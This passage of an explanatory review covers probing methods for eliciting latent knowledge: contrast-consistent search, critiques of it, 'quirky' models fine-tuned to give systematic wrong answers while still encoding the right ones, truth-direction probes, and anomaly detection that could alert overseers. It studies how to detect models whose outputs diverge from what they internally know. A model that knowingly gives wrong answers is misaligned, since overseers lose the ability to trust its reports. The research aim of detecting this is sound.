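The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would minimize this term, so the second term rewards confidence. Together, they give a loss of 0.25 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, 0.10 for 0.8 and 0.3, and zero for 1 and 0. Only the first term comes from the laws of probability. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 are coherent but have a loss of 0.16, so the method favors confident answers and would distort a posterior that was rightly uncertain.

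Burns and colleagues tested the unsupervised probe on ten datasets, including film reviews, short stories and questions about a passage. Across five models, its average accuracy was 71.2 percent, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers after a correction for their tendency to favour one label. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7 percent. Rewording the prompt changed the unsupervised probe's accuracy about half as much as it changed that of the models' answers. The loss does not determine which group of answers is true, so the researchers chose whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy.

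Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. Most models answered just as well, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the probe's accuracy on it went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. UnifiedQA seems to have still encoded the right answer in some cases where it gave a wrong one. Correctly answered questions at the start had much the same effect, so its answers may have got worse because the prompt was unfamiliar and not because it was imitating mistakes.

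*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that the loss cannot single out truth. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an odd number of letters, a probe has zero loss if it outputs 1 for the "Yes" copy and 0 for the "No" copy when the question has the property, and the reverse when it does not. The proof does not show that a linear probe can compute every such property, or that training would find one that does. Which property the probe learns depends on what is prominent in the activations.

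The researchers therefore added prominent properties and observed what the probes learned. They attached the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to each of a set of film reviews. For Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, the unsupervised probes had distinguished positive reviews from negative ones before the words were added. Afterwards they did no better than chance, and many detected the added word perfectly. In another test, the prompt stated whether someone called Alice thought the review was positive, and the probes predicted her opinion. A probe trained on correct labels continued to work well in all the experiments, so the activations still contained the right answer. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two copies, but the next most prominent difference may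 not be knowledge.

In the most realistic test, the prompt explained that Alice disliked capitalism and always gave the wrong topic for texts about companies, but it did not state her opinion on each text's topic. Nearly half of the contrast-consistent probes predicted her wrong answers for texts about companies while classifying other texts well. Two simpler unsupervised methods mostly gave the right topic.

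More consistency conditions might exclude words like "Banana", but they might not exclude Alice's beliefs, which could obey every law of probability. Burns argued in 2022 that a model would have only a few features that resemble truth in this way, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own belief. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because predicting text from the internet requires tracking what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. They also acknowledge that their probes may not have found Alice's belief. In the version that stated her opinion, a probe could succeed by detecting whether the word for her opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt.

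### Models trained to give wrong answers

Labels are still useful if people have them for easy questions and a probe trained on those also works on hard ones. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* by fine-tuning eight language models on each of 12 datasets, which gave 96 "quirky" models. They trained the models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained the name Bob. In Bob's addition problems, for example, a sum counts as true if its first digit is one too high, as in 23 + 45 = 78.

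The hardest test was to train probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt, and apply them to the hardest quarter, with Bob in the prompt. A probe trained on Alice's prompts could learn to track either the truth or the model's answer, because the two coincide there and differ only in Bob's prompts.

Mallen and colleagues measured how often a probe rated a true statement above a false one, where guessing would give 0.5. A probe trained to follow Bob's errors scored 0.53 on average, and one trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The table shows how much of this gap other probes closed on Bob's hard questions.

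| Probe | Training questions | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on pairs of answers | Alice's easy questions, with labels | 75% |
| Logistic regression on the prompt alone | Alice's easy questions, with labels | 68% |
| Contrast-consistent search | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| Contrast-consistent search | All questions | 15% |

The best probe thus scored about 0.79. When the training and test questions did not differ in difficulty, it closed 89 percent of the gap. The models had evidently kept information about the right answer while giving Bob's wrong one, and that information was easiest to find in the middle layers. The last row shows the setting contrast-consistent search was meant for, with unlabelled questions of every kind. The method did poorly there, which fits Farquhar and colleagues' finding that such probes pick up whatever is most prominent. The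 best probe closed 92 percent of the gap on sentiment but only 40 percent on science questions.

Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect unusual processing without working out the right answer. They recorded how the probe outputs varied across layers on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far new cases departed from that pattern. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95. Such a detector could alert the vault's owner that something is wrong without translating the predictor's concepts, but the owner would not learn from it what had happened.

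These results are encouraging for the direct translator, but the experiment was easier than the problem ARC describes. The models gained most of their knowledge in ordinary pretraining, and a small change to the weights then taught them Bob's errors. A network rewarded for such errors from the start might never form an accurate answer in its middle layers. Every question also had an answer that people could check and express in terms they already use.

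### Truth probes on unfamiliar statements

Many later studies train linear probes on labelled statements to find a truth direction, a direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones. The main question is whether a direction found with one kind of statement works for others. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reported that truth probes generalise well. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026), those probes transferred well to statements with simple logical changes, but less well to MMLU and TriviaQA, two broad tests of knowledge.

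Poulis and colleagues looked for the cause by varying the difficulty of statements while keeping the subject the same. Their simplest statements had the form "The city of Paris is in France." Others negated or combined such facts, or stated how many cities in a list belonged to a country. A separate set contained sums with one to three operations. They trained a probe at each layer of four models and focused on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers.

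A probe trained on simple statements about cities was almost perfect on new ones from layer 4 onwards. But from layer 4 to layer 10, it got negated statements almost exactly backwards, scoring true ones below false ones. A probe that only detected whether a city and a country belong together would make the same mistake, because "Paris is not in Australia" is true when the city and country don't belong together. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled negation well.

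The researchers then measured how much of the difference between true and false statements lay along each of two directions, one that reverses under negation and one that does not. At layer 7, the first accounted for about 38 percent of the difference and the second for about 10 percent. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33 percent, and after that the second dominated. Earlier work had studied layer 12 and concluded that a model needs both directions to represent truth, but Poulis and colleagues argue that this layer only shows an intermediate stage of the computation.

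Truth directions for arithmetic and for counting cities in longer lists appeared in later layers and were less stable from one layer to the next. Transfer became much worse when checking a statement required a few intermediate results. This is a serious limitation for the vault, because evaluating a plan too complicated for people to follow would presumably take many steps.

Telling the model to judge whether a statement was correct changed the truth direction and could improve transfer between factual tasks. This fits Burns and colleagues' earlier point that their probing method can find the verdict only when the model is actively evaluating the statement. A probe can therefore fail because the model has not worked out the answer for a given input, even if it has all the information it needs.

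Other methods try to recover what a model encodes instead of a verdict on a given statement. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word that appeared in neither its training data nor its prompt. Methods that read the activations recovered the word, but so did methods that used only the model's outputs, so the experiment does not show that reading the activations was necessary. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier work that trains a separate decoder to interpret activations. Its own method trains a second persona inside the model to report on them. The decoder and the persona are both reporters that learn from examples. If people can check only the easy examples, either could also learn to say what people would believe.

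### Encoding and belief

Even an accurate reading of the activations may not reveal what the network relies on. The network may represent a false proposition because someone else believes it. To predict that a guard will not raise the alarm after a hidden theft, it has to represent the guard's belief that the diamond is in the vault. It may also represent what the thief expects, or what a better-informed observer would conclude. Some of these beliefs will nearly always agree with the network's own estimate.

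In the vault example, suppose the guard believes whatever the screen shows. A probe for the guard's belief then gives the right answer about the diamond on 95 percent of nights, and on every night in a training set that leaves out hidden tampering. Its accuracy on the training set doesn't show whose belief it has found. Different parts of a network may also make separate estimates of the same fact, and a probe may find one that has little influence on the final prediction.

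Other beliefs may have no encoding of their own. A predictor might never explicitly represent that the vault has only one door, even though all its predictions assume this. A reporter would have to infer such a belief from how the network computes, and it could fill gaps with plausible guesses.

Farquhar and colleagues note that nobody has a well-defined procedure for establishing what a model knows, as opposed to what people know or think it knows. Some philosophers hold that a belief is a certain kind of internal representation, a family of views that Friedl and colleagues summarise, while others hold that it is a pattern in behaviour. A probe alone cannot establish that a model has a belief if beliefs are patterns in behaviour, and if they are internal representations, the probe still has to find the right one.

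A reasonable standard would count an encoded variable as the network's belief about the diamond if the variable changes with the evidence about the diamond and the network uses it as information about the diamond when making predictions. Suppose a predictor forecasts whether the guard will raise the alarm and what a scale under the pedestal will show. Changing the variable for the guard's belief should affect only the alarm forecast, while changing the variable for the diamond's presence should change the predicted scale reading even if the guard notices nothing. The edits to Othello-GPT and the belief patching of Ehrlich and colleagues are tests of this kind, but neither involved a second observer with false beliefs.

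The belief counts as knowledge only if it is true, and not merely by luck. A variable that only copies what the screen shows does not qualify, even when it is right. Researchers could check for such copying by staging thefts that the labellers cannot detect and testing whether the variable changes. The experiment with Bob's errors ran a similar test on questions with known answers, without needing to hide anything from the labellers.

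A reporter can be useful even if it falls short of this standard. Mallen and colleagues point out that a method can help without being more accurate than people if it makes different mistakes. If labellers miss 5 percent of thefts and a probe independently misses 20 percent, only 1 percent go undetected. If the probe has instead learned what the labellers would believe, it misses every theft they miss, so 5 percent still go undetected.
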